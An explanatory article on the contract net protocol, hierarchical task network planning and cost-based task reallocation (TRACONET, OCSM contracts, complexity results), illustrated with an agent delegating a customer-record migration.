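# Contract Net and hierarchical task networks as models of recursive task delegation

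## What are the contract net and the hierarchical task network?

The contract net and the hierarchical task network are two models, from 1970s artificial-intelligence research, of how agents can do a large task in parts. In the contract net, one agent announces a task, other agents bid to do it, and the announcer awards it to a bidder it judges suitable. The announcer is the task's manager and the winner is its contractor. These roles are specific to each task, so a contractor that delegates part of its work becomes the manager of that part. A hierarchical task network (HTN) describes how a task breaks into smaller tasks, and those into still smaller ones, until only steps that a machine can execute directly remain.

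The two models cover different questions about the same piece of work. Both questions come up again now that AI agents start other agents and pass work to them.

### Moving the customer records

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records from one hosting provider to another, and gives the job to an agent. The job has five parts: export the records from the old provider, convert them into the new provider's format, check the result against the originals, switch the company's applications over to the new copy, and delete the old copy. If the export goes wrong, the agent can run it again, and it can switch the applications back. It cannot undo the deletion. (Assume that the old provider keeps no backups.)

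The agent here is a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses actions in a loop. On each pass, the model reads its instructions and the results so far, then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this database query". Ordinary software around the model executes the request and adds the result to the text the model reads on the next pass. The actions the agent can take therefore depend on the tools and passwords this software holds.

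One of the tools may start another agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives a subtask, usually as a written instruction, runs its own loop and returns a result. If it can start further subagents, this creates a delegation chain from the person who made the first request to the agent that finally accesses the database.

### Dividing, allocating and authorising

Delegating the move takes three acts. Someone has to divide the job into these five parts, in this order. Someone has to allocate the parts, perhaps giving the conversion to an agent that has handled the new provider's format before. And someone has to authorise each agent by giving it the password or permission its part requires. People in an office often do all three in one sentence ("Take the export, here is the login"), which is probably why the acts are easy to confuse.

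In practice, the tasks in a plan can easily fail to match the permissions agents hold. A plan may contain the step "delete the old copy" although no agent has the right to delete anything. Or the agent assigned the export may have a database password that also permits deletion, which puts the records at risk even if the work was divided and allocated soundly.

HTN planning models how a task is divided, and the contract net models how the pieces are allocated, but neither was designed to handle authorisation. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) lists four activities: decomposing a problem, distributing the pieces, solving them, and combining the solutions. It applies the contract net to the distribution. It also distinguishes distributed problem solving from what it calls distributed processing, in which a network joins machines that already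 have separate jobs, such as payroll and order entry. Conflicting interests arise in distributed processing, so access control and protection become concerns. Davis and Smith were designing systems from scratch for one purpose, so they could assume that nodes would willingly accommodate one another. That assumption is fair for a sensor network with a single owner, but the protocol does not enforce it.

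An HTN can represent a permission as a fact that must be true before a step, but it has no separate act of granting permission and no record of who granted what to whom. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) discusses a traveller who wants to be in New York and has no driver's licence. A planner that looks only at the end result might have her learn to drive, get the licence and set off. The person who writes the HTN can rule this out by making driving an option only for someone who already has a licence. The HTN does not check that the licence is genuine, so that is left to whoever inspects it on the road.

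### Origins of the contract net

Reid Smith introduced the contract net in a one-page conference paper, *The Contract Net* (1977), and specified it fully in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). Processors had become cheap, and networks such as the ARPANET had shown how to connect them. Davis and Smith thought that coordinating twenty medium-sized machines might be much easier than building one machine twenty times as large. This hope gave rise to the field of distributed problem solving, in which researchers studied how many such machines could work on a single problem.

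Davis and Smith wanted no central controller. Sending data over a distance was slower than computing with it, and a node in charge of all the others would become a bottleneck, and its failure would stop the whole system. But without a central controller, no node sees the entire problem, so nodes may repeat or undo each other's work. They say that organised behaviour is hard to guarantee under these conditions, and offer the contract net as an initial step towards it.

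The protocol addresses what Smith calls the connection problem, in which nodes with tasks must find suitable idle nodes while idle nodes look for suitable tasks. The pattern came from human experts, who split a job that is too large, ask around, and pick from the colleagues who volunteer. *A Framework for Distributed Problem Solving* (Smith, 1979) describes task distribution as mutual selection, in which both sides choose.

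Smith's main example is a simulated network of sensors and processors that maintains a map of vehicle traffic over a wide area. A processing node selects sensors by how well they are spread out, whereas a sensor node selects the nearest processor, and the exchange of bids lets each apply its own criterion. To bid, a node must have a sensor and be in the right area. Both conditions concern ability, and the example does not address whether the node is allowed to report on the traffic. Smith does not claim to have invented contracting, and credits an earlier distributed computing system with a rudimentary bidding scheme for allocating resources.

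### Origins of hierarchical planning

HTNs descend from work on robots. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces automated planning to Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and to STRIPS, the planner that researchers there built for it in 1971. A STRIPS-style planner takes a condition that should hold at the end and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it.

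At the same institute, Earl Sacerdoti built NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), which worked from the top down. NOAH began with a one-step plan that amounted to "solve the given goal" and then filled in increasingly detailed actions (Sacerdoti, 1975, *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*). It also left the order of actions open wherever it could. Sacerdoti (1975) argues in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* that committing early to one order makes some problems needlessly difficult.

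NOAH was itself used to delegate tasks to a human. Tate (1976) describes its use in a system that guided an apprentice mechanic through jobs such as assembling an air compressor. The system broke a step down further only if the apprentice couldn't do it, so how far it divided a task depended on who was going to do it.

Austin Tate, in Edinburgh, extended NOAH into a planner named NONLIN. Operations researchers had good methods for scheduling a project once they had a chart of its jobs and their order, but they drew up the chart by hand and largely by intuition. In *Generating Project Networks*, Tate (1977) set out to help them draw up the chart, using house building as an example. He also fixed a fault in NOAH, which never reconsidered a choice of order and so could not solve some simple block-moving problems. NONLIN kept the alternatives so that it could try them later.

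Tate's notation classifies conditions by who is responsible for meeting them. For example, a carpet layer needs the floorboards laid before he starts, which is someone else's job. He is responsible for getting the carpet to the site, even if he subcontracts the details. Tate's "experts" are pieces of planning knowledge inside one program, so no separate agent takes on any work, although the arrangement sounds much like a contract net.

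*The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN* (Tate, 1983) traces all the planners in this family back to NOAH. For years they had little theory behind them. *UMCP* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) supplied a formal syntax and semantics. It also presented a planning procedure and proved it sound and complete, which means that any plan the procedure returns is correct, and if it reports failure, no plan exists.

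### States, actions, preconditions and effects

Planning research describes the world at a given moment by a state, the set of facts that are true at that moment. An action changes one state into another. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before an agent can execute it, and its effects are the facts that it makes true or false. Write $pre(a)$ for the preconditions of action $a$, $add(a)$ for the facts it makes true and $del(a)$ for the facts it makes false. An agent can execute $a$ in state $s$ if $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and the new state is

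$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a).$$

Everything that the action does not mention stays as it was.

Five facts are enough for a small model of the record move: the old copy exists, an export file exists, a new copy exists, someone has checked the new copy, and the applications use the new copy. Only the first is true at the start. The table lists the technically unavoidable preconditions for each action.

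| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Export | old copy exists | export file exists |
| Convert | export file exists | new copy exists |
| Check | old copy and new copy exist | new copy is checked |
| Switch over | new copy exists | applications use new copy |
| Delete | old copy exists | old copy no longer exists |

A STRIPS-style planner could be given the goal that the applications use the new copy and the old copy is gone. Four actions suffice: export, convert, switch over and delete. The deletion can go anywhere after the export, so there are three shortest plans, all correct for the problem as stated. None includes the check, and one deletes the old copy as soon as the export file exists, before anyone knows whether the file will convert.

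One remedy is to add preconditions, for instance that an agent may delete only after a successful check and a switch-over. Another is to use an HTN, where the user states a task and only plans that come from the permitted ways of dividing that task count as solutions. In an example from Erol and colleagues, buying a house achieves the goal of having a house but does not accomplish the task of building one. "Move the records" is a compound task, which an agent must break down before it can execute anything. A method is a rule that gives one way to break it down. If the only method for moving the records puts the check between conversion and switch-over, and the deletion last, no plan can skip the check or delete early. The five parts are primitive tasks, the HTN name for actions, if some agent can execute each of them directly.

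Even the full five-step plan leaves behind the export file, which contains a complete set of customer data. The planner includes no step to delete it because neither the goal nor the method calls for its removal.

In this model, an action is irreversible if no available action can undo its effect. Deletion is irreversible because no action in the table makes "old copy exists" true again. In Aiello and Georgievski's introductory example, where a person gets keys, opens a door and leaves the house, every action has an inverse. Like classical planning, the model also assumes that the planner has complete information about the state, that actions always have their stated effects, and that nothing else changes the world in the meantime. But a real export can fail halfway through, and customers keep placing orders while it runs.

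### A short primer on complexity

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory they require in the worst case as the input grows. Two such problems matter for HTNs: deciding whether a task can be decomposed into an executable sequence of actions (plan existence), and deciding whether a given sequence is a permitted decomposition of the task (plan verification).

The input size, $n$, is the length of the problem's description. A short description can cover a huge number of possibilities. The five facts above allow $2^5 = 32$ states, and fifty would allow about $10^{15}$. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million versions of a single "load" action for 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

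In the table below, $p(n)$ stands for some polynomial, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

| Class | What membership means |
|---|---|
| P | An algorithm finds the answer in time $p(n)$ |
| NP | Every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in time $p(n)$ |
| PSPACE | An algorithm finds the answer with memory $p(n)$, however long it takes |
| EXPTIME | An algorithm finds the answer in time $2^{p(n)}$ |
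| NEXPTIME | Every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in time $2^{p(n)}$ |
| EXPSPACE | An algorithm finds the answer with memory $2^{p(n)}$ |

Each class contains the ones above it. Nobody has proved that any two neighbours in the table differ, though most researchers expect that they do. Among classes further apart, P is known to be smaller than EXPTIME, NP smaller than NEXPTIME, and PSPACE smaller than EXPSPACE. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, an algorithm that needs $n^2$ steps finishes in a few millionths of a second when $n = 50$, while one that needs $2^n$ steps takes about thirteen days. At $n = 100$, the second algorithm would need about forty trillion years.

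A problem is hard for a class if an algorithm can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. For example, plan existence in classical planning is PSPACE-complete. Hardness and completeness describe the worst case, so a particular job, such as the record move, may be easy.

Undecidable problems lie outside all of these classes, because no algorithm can give the right answer on every input, whatever time and memory it has. Plan existence for unrestricted HTNs is one such problem. In *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, Geier and Bercher (2011) remark that this is odd, since researchers introduced the hierarchy to make planning easier, yet it makes planning undecidable even in a setting where classical planning is only PSPACE-complete. A program can still try the possible decompositions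 one after another, and it will eventually find a plan if there is one. If there is none, it may run forever. Restricting the HTN can make plan existence decidable, and Erol and colleagues showed that a fixed order among all the subtasks is enough.

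## How does a manager hand a task to a contractor?

Each of the record move's five parts still needs an agent to do it. In the contract net, the manager finds one by announcing the task, collecting bids and awarding the task to a bidder. Later messages return results to the manager or stop the work.

Smith designed the protocol for a network of nodes, each a processor with its own memory and procedures. Any node can message any other, and a lower software layer delivers the messages reliably. He tried the protocol in CNET, a simulator he wrote in a dialect of Lisp.

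### Announcing the task

In the traffic-mapping example, node 25 has the computing power to analyse signals but no sensors, so it needs other nodes to detect them. It broadcasts a task announcement with four main slots. The table shows how node 25 fills these slots and how the record-moving agent might fill them to find a contractor for the conversion.

| Slot | Purpose | Node 25's signal task | Converting the records |
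|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility specification | Conditions a node must meet to bid | Has a sensor, is in area A | Has a converter for the new format |
| Task abstraction | Short description for comparing tasks | Signal task, manager at 47°N 17°E | Convert two million customer records |
| Bid specification | Information the manager wants in a bid | Position, name and type of every sensor | Completion time, earlier conversions |
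| Expiration time | Deadline for bids | 17:30 on 28 February 1979 | Noon today |

The eligibility specification saves messages because a node that fails it doesn't bid. Each node checks its own eligibility. In the simulator source code printed in *Contract Net Code and Sample Output Interlisp Dec 1978* (Smith, 1978), only the node that receives an announcement or an award runs the check.

The task abstraction is also kept brief to limit message traffic. Smith rejects using a single priority number, which would be even briefer, because all nodes would have to agree on what makes a task important, and importance may have more than one dimension.

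A manager that already has the names of suitable nodes can address the announcement to them alone. Davis and Smith give an example from higher up in the same network. The monitor node has to map the whole region, and it has the names of the nodes that could each map one area. It leaves the eligibility slot blank and requests only their positions, then uses the positions in the bids to set the boundaries between areas. The manager finishes dividing the task only after it receives the bids, so division doesn't always come before allocation.

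The protocol fixes the slots but not their contents. Nodes share a simple language of objects, attributes and values, in which a statement might be "task, type, signal". CNET supplies general words such as "task" and "type", and the user adds words such as "sensor" for each application. Smith concedes that the user has to work out the content for each particular problem, and that this remains difficult.

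### Bidding and awarding

A node keeps collecting announcements while it works. It drops the tasks it is ineligible for and ranks the others. When it finishes its current task it may bid, and it gets an opportunity each time a new announcement arrives or an old one reaches its deadline. At each opportunity it can send one bid or wait for a better task.

Sensor node 42 ranks signal tasks by its distance from the manager, because long links are unreliable. A closer manager might always announce later, so the node waits until just before the deadline set by the nearest manager it has heard from, which is node 25. Then it bids. The bid gives its position as 62°N 9°W and lists three sensors: S1 and S2, both of type S, and T1, of type T. (The coordinates must be placeholders. They put the two nodes more than 2,300 kilometres apart, one in Hungary and the other in the sea near the Faroe Islands.)

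Node 25 ranks the bids as they come in. In general, a manager can make an award before the deadline if a bid is satisfactory. If no bid is satisfactory by the deadline, it can accept the best one or announce the task again, either immediately or after a wait. Node 25 is looking for several contractors that together cover its area with a suitable mix of sensors. It sends node 42 an award that names S1 and S2 as the sensors to use.

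Node 42's bid offered sensor T1, but the award leaves it out. The award is an instruction about which sensors to use, and it doesn't prevent node 42 from switching T1 on.

If a bidder lacks a procedure that the task needs, it can list the procedure as a requirement in its bid, and the manager sends the code along with the award. This works only for things that a message can carry, so a bidder can acquire a signal-processing routine this way but not a sensor. Unless the user writes another rule, CNET prefers the bid that requires the least. In the record move, a bidder could also list a password as a requirement, since a message can carry one, and the protocol has no rule about whether the manager should supply it.

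### Mutual selection

Davis and Smith explain what is new about the contract net by comparing it with an ordinary subroutine call. The programmer who writes the call decides in advance which routine will run, so neither side has any choice when the program executes. They also consider a shared list from which idle processors choose their own tasks, which gives the node that posted a task no control over which processor takes it.

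In the contract net, the manager and the contractor both choose. Each needs to know the facts the other has put into its slots, but not the other's criterion for choosing. Either can also turn down every option. A manager that receives five poor bids may reject them all and try again later, which Davis and Smith distinguish from receiving no bids.

The manager and potential contractors negotiate only over who does the task. The manager's definition of the task is fixed, and Davis and Smith list negotiation over it as future work. They also assume that nodes willingly accommodate one another, which isn't true when agents bid for their own gain.

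### Binding bids

A node cannot refuse the award of a task it has bid on, and it can have several bids open at once. Suppose an idle agent bids on the conversion and, before it hears back, also bids on writing a report for another manager. If both managers choose it, the agent has to do both jobs. The task awarded second waits in its queue, perhaps while another agent that could have started at once sits idle.

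Smith considers three solutions, each with a drawback. Nodes could be allowed to refuse awards, as in the earlier bidding scheme he credits, but every award would then need at least one more message to confirm it, and several refusals in a row would need many more. Nodes could hold only one open bid at a time, but a losing bidder would then sit idle until the deadline passed and it could infer that it had lost. Managers could tell the losers immediately, but with several bidders per task this would greatly increase message traffic, and it would help only when a manager makes its award before the deadline.

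Smith accepts occasional double awards but limits their effects. Only idle nodes may bid, and they may send only one bid at each opportunity, so a node is less likely to collect far more work than it can do. Within a node, a paused contract that is ready to resume goes ahead of one that hasn't started. Otherwise contracts wait in order of arrival, and nothing interrupts a running task, so an urgent job can get stuck behind a trivial one. Smith was still looking for good criteria for interrupting a task, and he describes all of these choices as tentative.

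### When nobody bids

Because only idle nodes bid, a manager that receives no bids can't determine why. The suitable nodes may all be busy or have ranked the task too low, or there may be no suitable node. The manager normally announces the task again. If it still receives no bids, it can request an immediate response. Nodes then reply with either a bid or a message that they are busy, are ineligible, or have ranked the task low.

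If all the nodes are busy or have ranked the task low, the manager can wait and announce it again later. If none are eligible, Smith suggests that the manager loosen the eligibility specification. This is sensible if the conditions were only there to get the task done well. But if the record-moving agent required a contractor to keep customer data inside the country, it might drop that condition while loosening the specification to get a bid, because nothing in the announcement distinguishes safeguards from preferences.

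On a busy network, most task announcements go unanswered and use up capacity, so the protocol also lets an idle node start the exchange. The node broadcasts that it is available, describes its abilities and the kind of task it would accept, and sets a deadline. A manager with an unassigned task awards it to the node if the node accepts that kind of task and meets the task's conditions. If several of the manager's tasks qualify, CNET chooses the oldest because it is the least likely to be assigned through an announcement.

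A manager that knows which node it needs can skip the announcement and bids and award the task directly. Smith calls this a directed contract. Because the chosen node has made no binding offer, it may refuse, giving a reason such as being ineligible or having no procedures for this type of task. By default in CNET, the node accepts if it is eligible and has the procedures, and if it refuses, the manager announces the task to everyone. The written instruction that starts a subagent is more like a directed contract than an award after bidding.

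### Reports and order

A contractor sends a final report when it has finished, or an interim report when it has partial results. After an interim report, it can pause until the manager tells it to continue. Smith intended the pause for tasks that produce a series of results, where the manager may not need them all. The record-moving agent could also use the pause as a checkpoint, with the exporter sending the first thousand records and waiting while someone looks at them.

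A manager can also control the order of its subcontracts. For each one, it can record predecessors, which are the subcontracts that must be complete before it announces this one. Smith included the predecessor slot for planning applications and cites Sacerdoti's work on NOAH, so the contract net already had a place for a plan's ordering. In the record move, the agent would list the check and the switch-over as predecessors of the deletion, so it wouldn't announce the deletion, and no contractor could win it, until both were complete.

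Smith's condition requires only that the predecessors be complete, and a check can be complete even if it found errors. By default, a report's contents are only stored. Unless the user writes a procedure that reads the result and withholds the next announcement, a failed check would satisfy the ordering as well as a successful one.

### Ending a contract

The manager can end a contract at any time by sending a termination message. The contractor then stops the task and ends all of its outstanding subcontracts in the same way, and so on down the delegation chain. Each node keeps a list of the subcontracts it has given out and the nodes that hold them, so a manager doesn't need to keep track of any nodes below its own contractors.

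*Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (Smith, 1980) illustrates termination with the puzzle of placing $N$ queens on an $N \times N$ board so that none can capture another. The first node creates $N$ boards, each with a queen in a different row of the first column, and announces each board as a task. The contractors create a new board for each square in the second column where they can add a queen without either queen being able to capture the other. They then announce these boards as tasks, so the number of contracts can multiply with each column. Every task is of the same type, extending a board, and generally goes to the first bidder.

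A node that completes a board, or finds that it can't extend one, reports to its manager. As soon as any manager has received enough solutions, it terminates its contractors' remaining tasks and reports to its own manager, which does the same once it has enough. Unnecessary work therefore stops branch by branch, and no node has to wait for a decision from the top.

Termination has limits that matter more for customer records than for chessboards. It ends outstanding work but doesn't undo completed work, so a termination that arrives after the deletion doesn't bring the old copy back. It may also take effect late. In the Smith code of 1978, a task suspends itself whenever it calls one of the simulator's own functions, and a terminated task stops only at such a point. The termination message also travels down through every contractor, so if one has crashed, the nodes below it may never receive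 the message.

### Replacing a contractor that fails

If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure, announce the task again and award it to another node. This is possible because every task has a manager that remains responsible for it, and Smith counts it among the protocol's main advantages. He doesn't specify how the manager detects the failure. One way would be an exchange like the "Hello" and "I heard you" messages that ARPANET machines used to check on each other, which his message format has room for.

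Each node keeps its recently finished contracts for a while so that the results aren't lost if the manager crashes. Davis and Smith add that on a quiet network a manager could award the same contract to several nodes from the start, in case one fails.

Both the second award and the duplicate award are safe only if doing a task twice is harmless. Repeating a sensor reading does no harm. In the record move, repeating the export only takes extra time, but repeating the conversion might enter customers into the new database twice if the first contractor had got halfway. A silent node may also still be working, so a manager that awards its task again may unknowingly have two contractors on the same job.

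### Independent subtasks that are large enough

Smith says the protocol suits problems that divide into "relatively independent subtasks", with little need for global information or synchronisation, because nodes can then work without much contact. When contractors do need to communicate directly, each contract can list the related contractors. In the traffic network, for instance, a node that is classifying a vehicle can request more data from a sensor node without going through the managers in between. But the protocol loses most of its benefit on a problem that needs constant contact of this kind.

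By this standard, the record move is a mediocre fit for the contract net. The check needs the converted records, and the conversion needs the export, so most of the time only one of the five parts can proceed. The contract net can find a good contractor for each part but won't make the whole move much faster. The export alone fits better, because twenty agents could each export the records of one country's customers without communicating.

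Subtasks also have to be large. Davis and Smith see no point in negotiating over a bit of arithmetic or a simple database lookup. Smith works out the effect for a search through a regular tree, in which every position leads to $b$ further positions, down to a depth of $d$. The tree contains

$$n = \frac{b^{d+1} - 1}{b - 1}$$

positions. Let $t_g$ be the time a processor takes to generate one position and $t_c$ the time it takes to hand one to another processor. A single processor that searches the whole tree generates $n - 1$ positions one after another. (The formula ignores the time it spends choosing which to expand next.) If there are always enough free processors, the search takes only as long as its slowest path, on which processors generate $b$ positions at each of $d$ levels and make $d - 1$ handovers. The speedup is therefore about

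$$S \approx \frac{n - 1}{db + (d - 1)\,t_c/t_g}.$$

With $b = 2$ and $d = 10$, a single processor must generate 2,046 positions. Distributing the search would make it about 102 times faster if handovers took no time, 71 times faster if a handover took as long as generating one position, and 2.2 times faster if it took a hundred times as long. If a handover took more than about 225 times as long as generating a position, a single processor would finish sooner.

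### The FIPA version

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, later turned the contract net into an industry standard. It published a preliminary specification in August 2000 (FIPA, 2000) and made the protocol a standard in December 2002 (FIPA, 2002). FIPA calls its version a minor modification that adds rejection and confirmation messages.

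The manager, which FIPA calls the initiator, sends a call for proposals. Each recipient either proposes or refuses. After the deadline, the manager accepts one, several or none of the proposals and rejects the rest. A proposal is binding once the manager accepts it. The contractor reports that it has finished, with or without a result, or that it has failed.

| | Smith | FIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to an announcement | A bid, otherwise silence unless the manager asks for an immediate response | A proposal or a refusal |
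| Content of an offer | The bidder's relevant abilities and needs | The bidder's conditions, such as price or completion time |
| Time of the award | As soon as a bid is satisfactory | After the deadline |
| Late offer | At worst, a poorer choice of contractor | Automatic rejection |
| Losing bidders | Hear nothing | Receive a rejection |
| Stopping a task | Termination, which ends subcontracts too | Cancellation, which can fail |

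The extra messages in FIPA's protocol remove some of the guesswork that Smith accepted to save traffic. Losing bidders receive confirmation that they are free, and a manager that receives no proposals can at least identify the agents that refused. With twenty agents, five offers and one winner, Smith's basic protocol needs eight messages if a broadcast counts as one: the announcement, five bids, the award and the final report. FIPA's needs 27, because all twenty agents reply and all five bidders are told the outcome. The added traffic is small for a modern network, but it wouldn't have been for the radio links that Smith and Davis had in mind.

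FIPA also makes failure a separate message type. In Smith's queens program, a node that can't extend a board writes "failure" into an ordinary report, so the manager has to read the report to find out. A FIPA agent can also reply at any point that it hasn't understood a message. This may end the exchange and void any commitments made in it, although FIPA warns that ending everything may be wrong when other bidders are still taking part. A manager that already knows which contractor it needs can use FIPA's separate request protocol, which serves much the same purpose as Smith's directed contract and still lets the contractor refuse.

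The biggest difference from Smith's design is that FIPA's manager has to ask a contractor to stop, whereas Smith's could order it to. FIPA's manager may cancel at any point, and the standard treats this as notice that the manager has lost interest and that the exchange should end in a way acceptable to both sides. The contractor replies either that it has stopped or that the cancellation has failed. If the record-moving agent tried to cancel a deletion that had already happened, a contractor that follows the standard would tell it that the cancellation had failed.

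FIPA's specification also explicitly does not address the effects of cancelling an action, or what happens when one protocol runs inside another, as it does whenever a contractor calls for proposals of its own. Each exchange has a unique conversation identifier, and a cancellation applies to the exchange with that identifier. A contractor that has subcontracted the export can therefore accept a cancellation and follow every rule in the standard without passing it on, while its subcontractor keeps copying customer records.

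## Does bidding find a good allocation, and what does finding one cost?

Smith left the user to write the rules for choosing a task or a bidder. In the traffic network, sensor nodes choose tasks by distance, and managers choose bidders by how well the sensors are spread out. These two measures can't be added together to show how well the network as a whole is doing.

Tuomas Sandholm proposed cost as a common measure. In his version of the contract net, a manager passes a task to a contractor only if the contractor can do it for less. Sandholm (1993) built this rule into TRACONET (Transportation Cooperation Net), a system in which the dispatch centres of different companies trade deliveries.

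### Marginal cost as a price

Let $c(T)$ be the cost to an agent of doing a set of tasks $T$ in the cheapest way it can. If the agent takes on another task $t$, its marginal cost is

$$c(T \cup \{t\}) - c(T).$$

For a delivery, the cost of adding a task is the cost of the detour. A lorry that already passes the customer's door can take the parcel at almost no extra cost, whereas a centre with no lorry in the area has to send one. Conversely, an agent saves $c(T) - c(T \setminus \{t\})$ by handing over a task $t$ it already holds.

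In TRACONET, the manager announces this saving as the most it will pay. Each centre that receives the announcement works out its own marginal cost and bids that amount if it is below the maximum. The manager waits for a fixed time, checks that the deal is still profitable, and awards the delivery to the lowest bidder. In Sandholm's tests, the price was halfway between the manager's maximum and the bid. If the manager would save €40 and the bidder's detour costs €24, the price is €32 and each side is €8 better off.

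Neither centre has to reveal its routes or care about the other's profits, so the scheme can work between competitors as well as colleagues. It assumes honest figures, since a bidder that overstated its €24 would collect more. The price also covers only the bidder's own costs. In the record move, an agent that sends customer data over an unencrypted connection might well make the lowest bid, because the company and its customers would suffer the harm if someone intercepted the data.

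Even an honest agent may not know its own costs. Finding the cheapest routes for a whole fleet takes exponential time, so a TRACONET agent estimates its marginal cost by fitting the new delivery into its current routes without rearranging them. If a manager underestimates what it would save by handing off a delivery, other centres may not bid on it even when they could do it more cheaply. Overestimating does less harm, because the manager can still reject the bids.

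### The delivery experiment

Sandholm tested the system on one week of real data from five dispatch centres around Finland, with 771 deliveries and 77 vehicles. One company owned three of the centres and another owned two. Each centre's agent ran on its own workstation and first planned routes for its own deliveries, using a quick heuristic. The agents then began to trade, and in half an hour each completed 100 to 200 rounds of a loop of bidding, awarding, taking awards and announcing. Sandholm calls the savings considerable, and they apparently came to 17% of total transport costs.

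Sandholm's experiment compares the agents with centres that plan alone. Sandholm gives no figure for the cheapest possible allocation, which would have been very hard to compute for a problem of this size, so the experiment doesn't show how much more the agents could have saved.

### How single-task contracts get stuck

Every profitable contract lowers the total cost, so the agents can never return to an earlier allocation and must eventually stop trading. They may stop before they find the cheapest allocation, though. Suppose the record-moving company has agent A running in Europe and agent B running in the United States, and they must export two sets of records. An agent can export records from its own continent for €1 and from the other for €5. An agent that does both exports must also rent a larger machine for €6.

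| Tasks held | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| European export | €1 | €5 |
| American export | €5 | €1 |
| Both | €12 | €12 |

A happens to hold the American export and B the European one, for a total cost of €10. If B announces the European export, it will pay at most €5, the amount it would save. But taking it on would raise A's cost from €5 to €12, so A needs at least €7 and doesn't bid. The same happens if A announces the American export. No single transfer lowers the total, but swapping the two exports would reduce it to €2.

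A and B could reach the same result in two steps, with A taking the European export first and B then taking the American one. But the first step raises the total to €12, so at least one agent has to accept a loss and trust the other to complete the second step. *Formal Properties of Argumentation and Negotiation Frameworks* (Dunne, 2009) reprints a 2005 paper by Dunne, Michael Wooldridge and Michael Laurence. They defend an agent that refuses, because the other side has no obligation to make the next offer once the agent has accepted the loss. They compare its caution to that of people who won't pay into a chain letter, whatever it promises them later.

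Single-task contracts also fail when one agent should hand over several tasks together. Suppose a centre sends a lorry 100 kilometres to deliver two parcels in the same village. Giving away one parcel saves almost nothing because the lorry must still deliver the other. Another centre might be able to take both with a ten-kilometre detour, but if the first centre announces the parcels one at a time, it will offer too little for either.

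### Larger contracts

TRACONET could therefore announce deliveries in groups. One of its heuristics paired two neighbouring stops on a route if removing both would save sufficiently more than removing one. But Sandholm points out that trading only in pairs isn't enough either, because moving one task or three may still be profitable when no pair can be moved profitably.

In later work, he distinguished four types of contract by the task transfers each allows at once. Each type can leave the agents at a local optimum, an allocation that no further contract of that type improves.

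| Type | What changes hands | An improvement it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One task, from one agent to another | Both parcels for the village |
| Cluster | Several tasks, from one agent to another | The exchange of the two exports |
| Swap | One task in each direction between two agents | Both parcels for the village |
| Multi-agent | Single tasks among three or more agents | Both parcels, if only two centres are involved |

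The multi-agent type is for cases where A could do B's task efficiently, B could do C's and C could do A's. A swap between any two of them may not benefit both, but all three can gain if each takes the task it can do efficiently.

Even with all four types available, the agents can get stuck. None of the four lets one agent trade two tasks for one of another agent's, even when that is the only possible improvement. Sandholm combined the four types into the OCSM contract (original, cluster, swap and multi-agent), which can move any tasks among any agents in one step. He proved that any sequence of individually rational OCSM contracts, meaning ones that leave every participant better off after payments, reaches the allocation with the lowest total cost in a finite number of steps.

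A contract is individually rational exactly when it lowers the total cost, because only then can the agents share a saving so that everyone involved gains. From any allocation that isn't the cheapest, one OCSM contract leads directly to the cheapest, so the agents always have at least one profitable contract left. Each contract they make lowers the total, and there are only finitely many allocations, so they eventually reach the cheapest one.

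Finding the right contract can be hard because $n$ agents and $m$ tasks have $n^m$ possible allocations, or about ten trillion for twenty agents and ten tasks. The agents might look for any improvement rather than the best one, but then they may need a very large number of contracts. For large problems, Sandholm considered it more important to find the best allocation possible in limited time. Negotiation suits this goal because the agents can stop at any point and still have a workable allocation that is no worse than the one they started with.

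### The difficulty of predicting where deals lead

If agents can trade only a few tasks at a time, a designer might want to know in advance whether the agents can reach a particular allocation. Dunne, Wooldridge and Laurence studied this question for resources that agents want, rather than tasks that burden them. They supposed that the designer knows how much every agent values every set of resources. They then asked whether a sequence of individually rational deals leads from a given starting allocation to a given target that is better overall, if each deal moves at most $k$ resources from one agent to another.

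They proved that this problem is NP-hard for every fixed $k$, even with only two agents. For $k = 1$, it remains NP-hard even if adding resources to a set never lowers the set's value to any agent. The problem also stays hard if $k$ grows with the number of resources, up to a third of them.

The proof for $k = 1$ turns a standard NP-complete problem into a negotiation. The problem has $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_4$ is false, or $x_7$ is true". It asks whether some choice of values meets every condition. The negotiation has $2n$ items, two for each variable, so $x_1$ has the items "$x_1$ is true" and "$x_1$ is false". The second agent starts with all the items, and the goal is for the first agent to end up with them all. The second agent values each item at 1 and the first generally values each at 2, so moving an item to the first agent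 normally produces a gain of 1.

The one exception is when the first agent holds exactly $n$ items. These are worth $2n$ to it if they give each variable one value and meet all the conditions, but only $2n - 1$ otherwise. If they are worth $2n - 1$, transferring the $n$th item produces no gain, so the agents won't do it. Items move one at a time, so the first agent must hold exactly $n$ before it can hold more. The negotiation can therefore reach its target only if all the conditions can be met at once, and anyone who could quickly predict its outcome could quickly solve the original problem.

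The result also applies to tasks. Items become tasks if each agent's cost is a large fixed amount for every item it holds, minus the value it places on its set of items. The fixed amounts add up to the same total however the items are allocated, so the same deals are profitable as before.

Guessing a sequence of deals and then checking it is not enough to put the prediction problem in NP, because the sequence can be too long to check in polynomial time. Dunne (2005), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, constructed cases in which the number of rational deals needed grows exponentially with the number of resources. If agents accepted temporary losses, moving each resource once would be enough. He also found reallocations that $k$ agents can complete in one deal, but that take exponentially many deals if at most $k - 1$ agents can join each one, and are impossible if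 at most $k - 2$ can.

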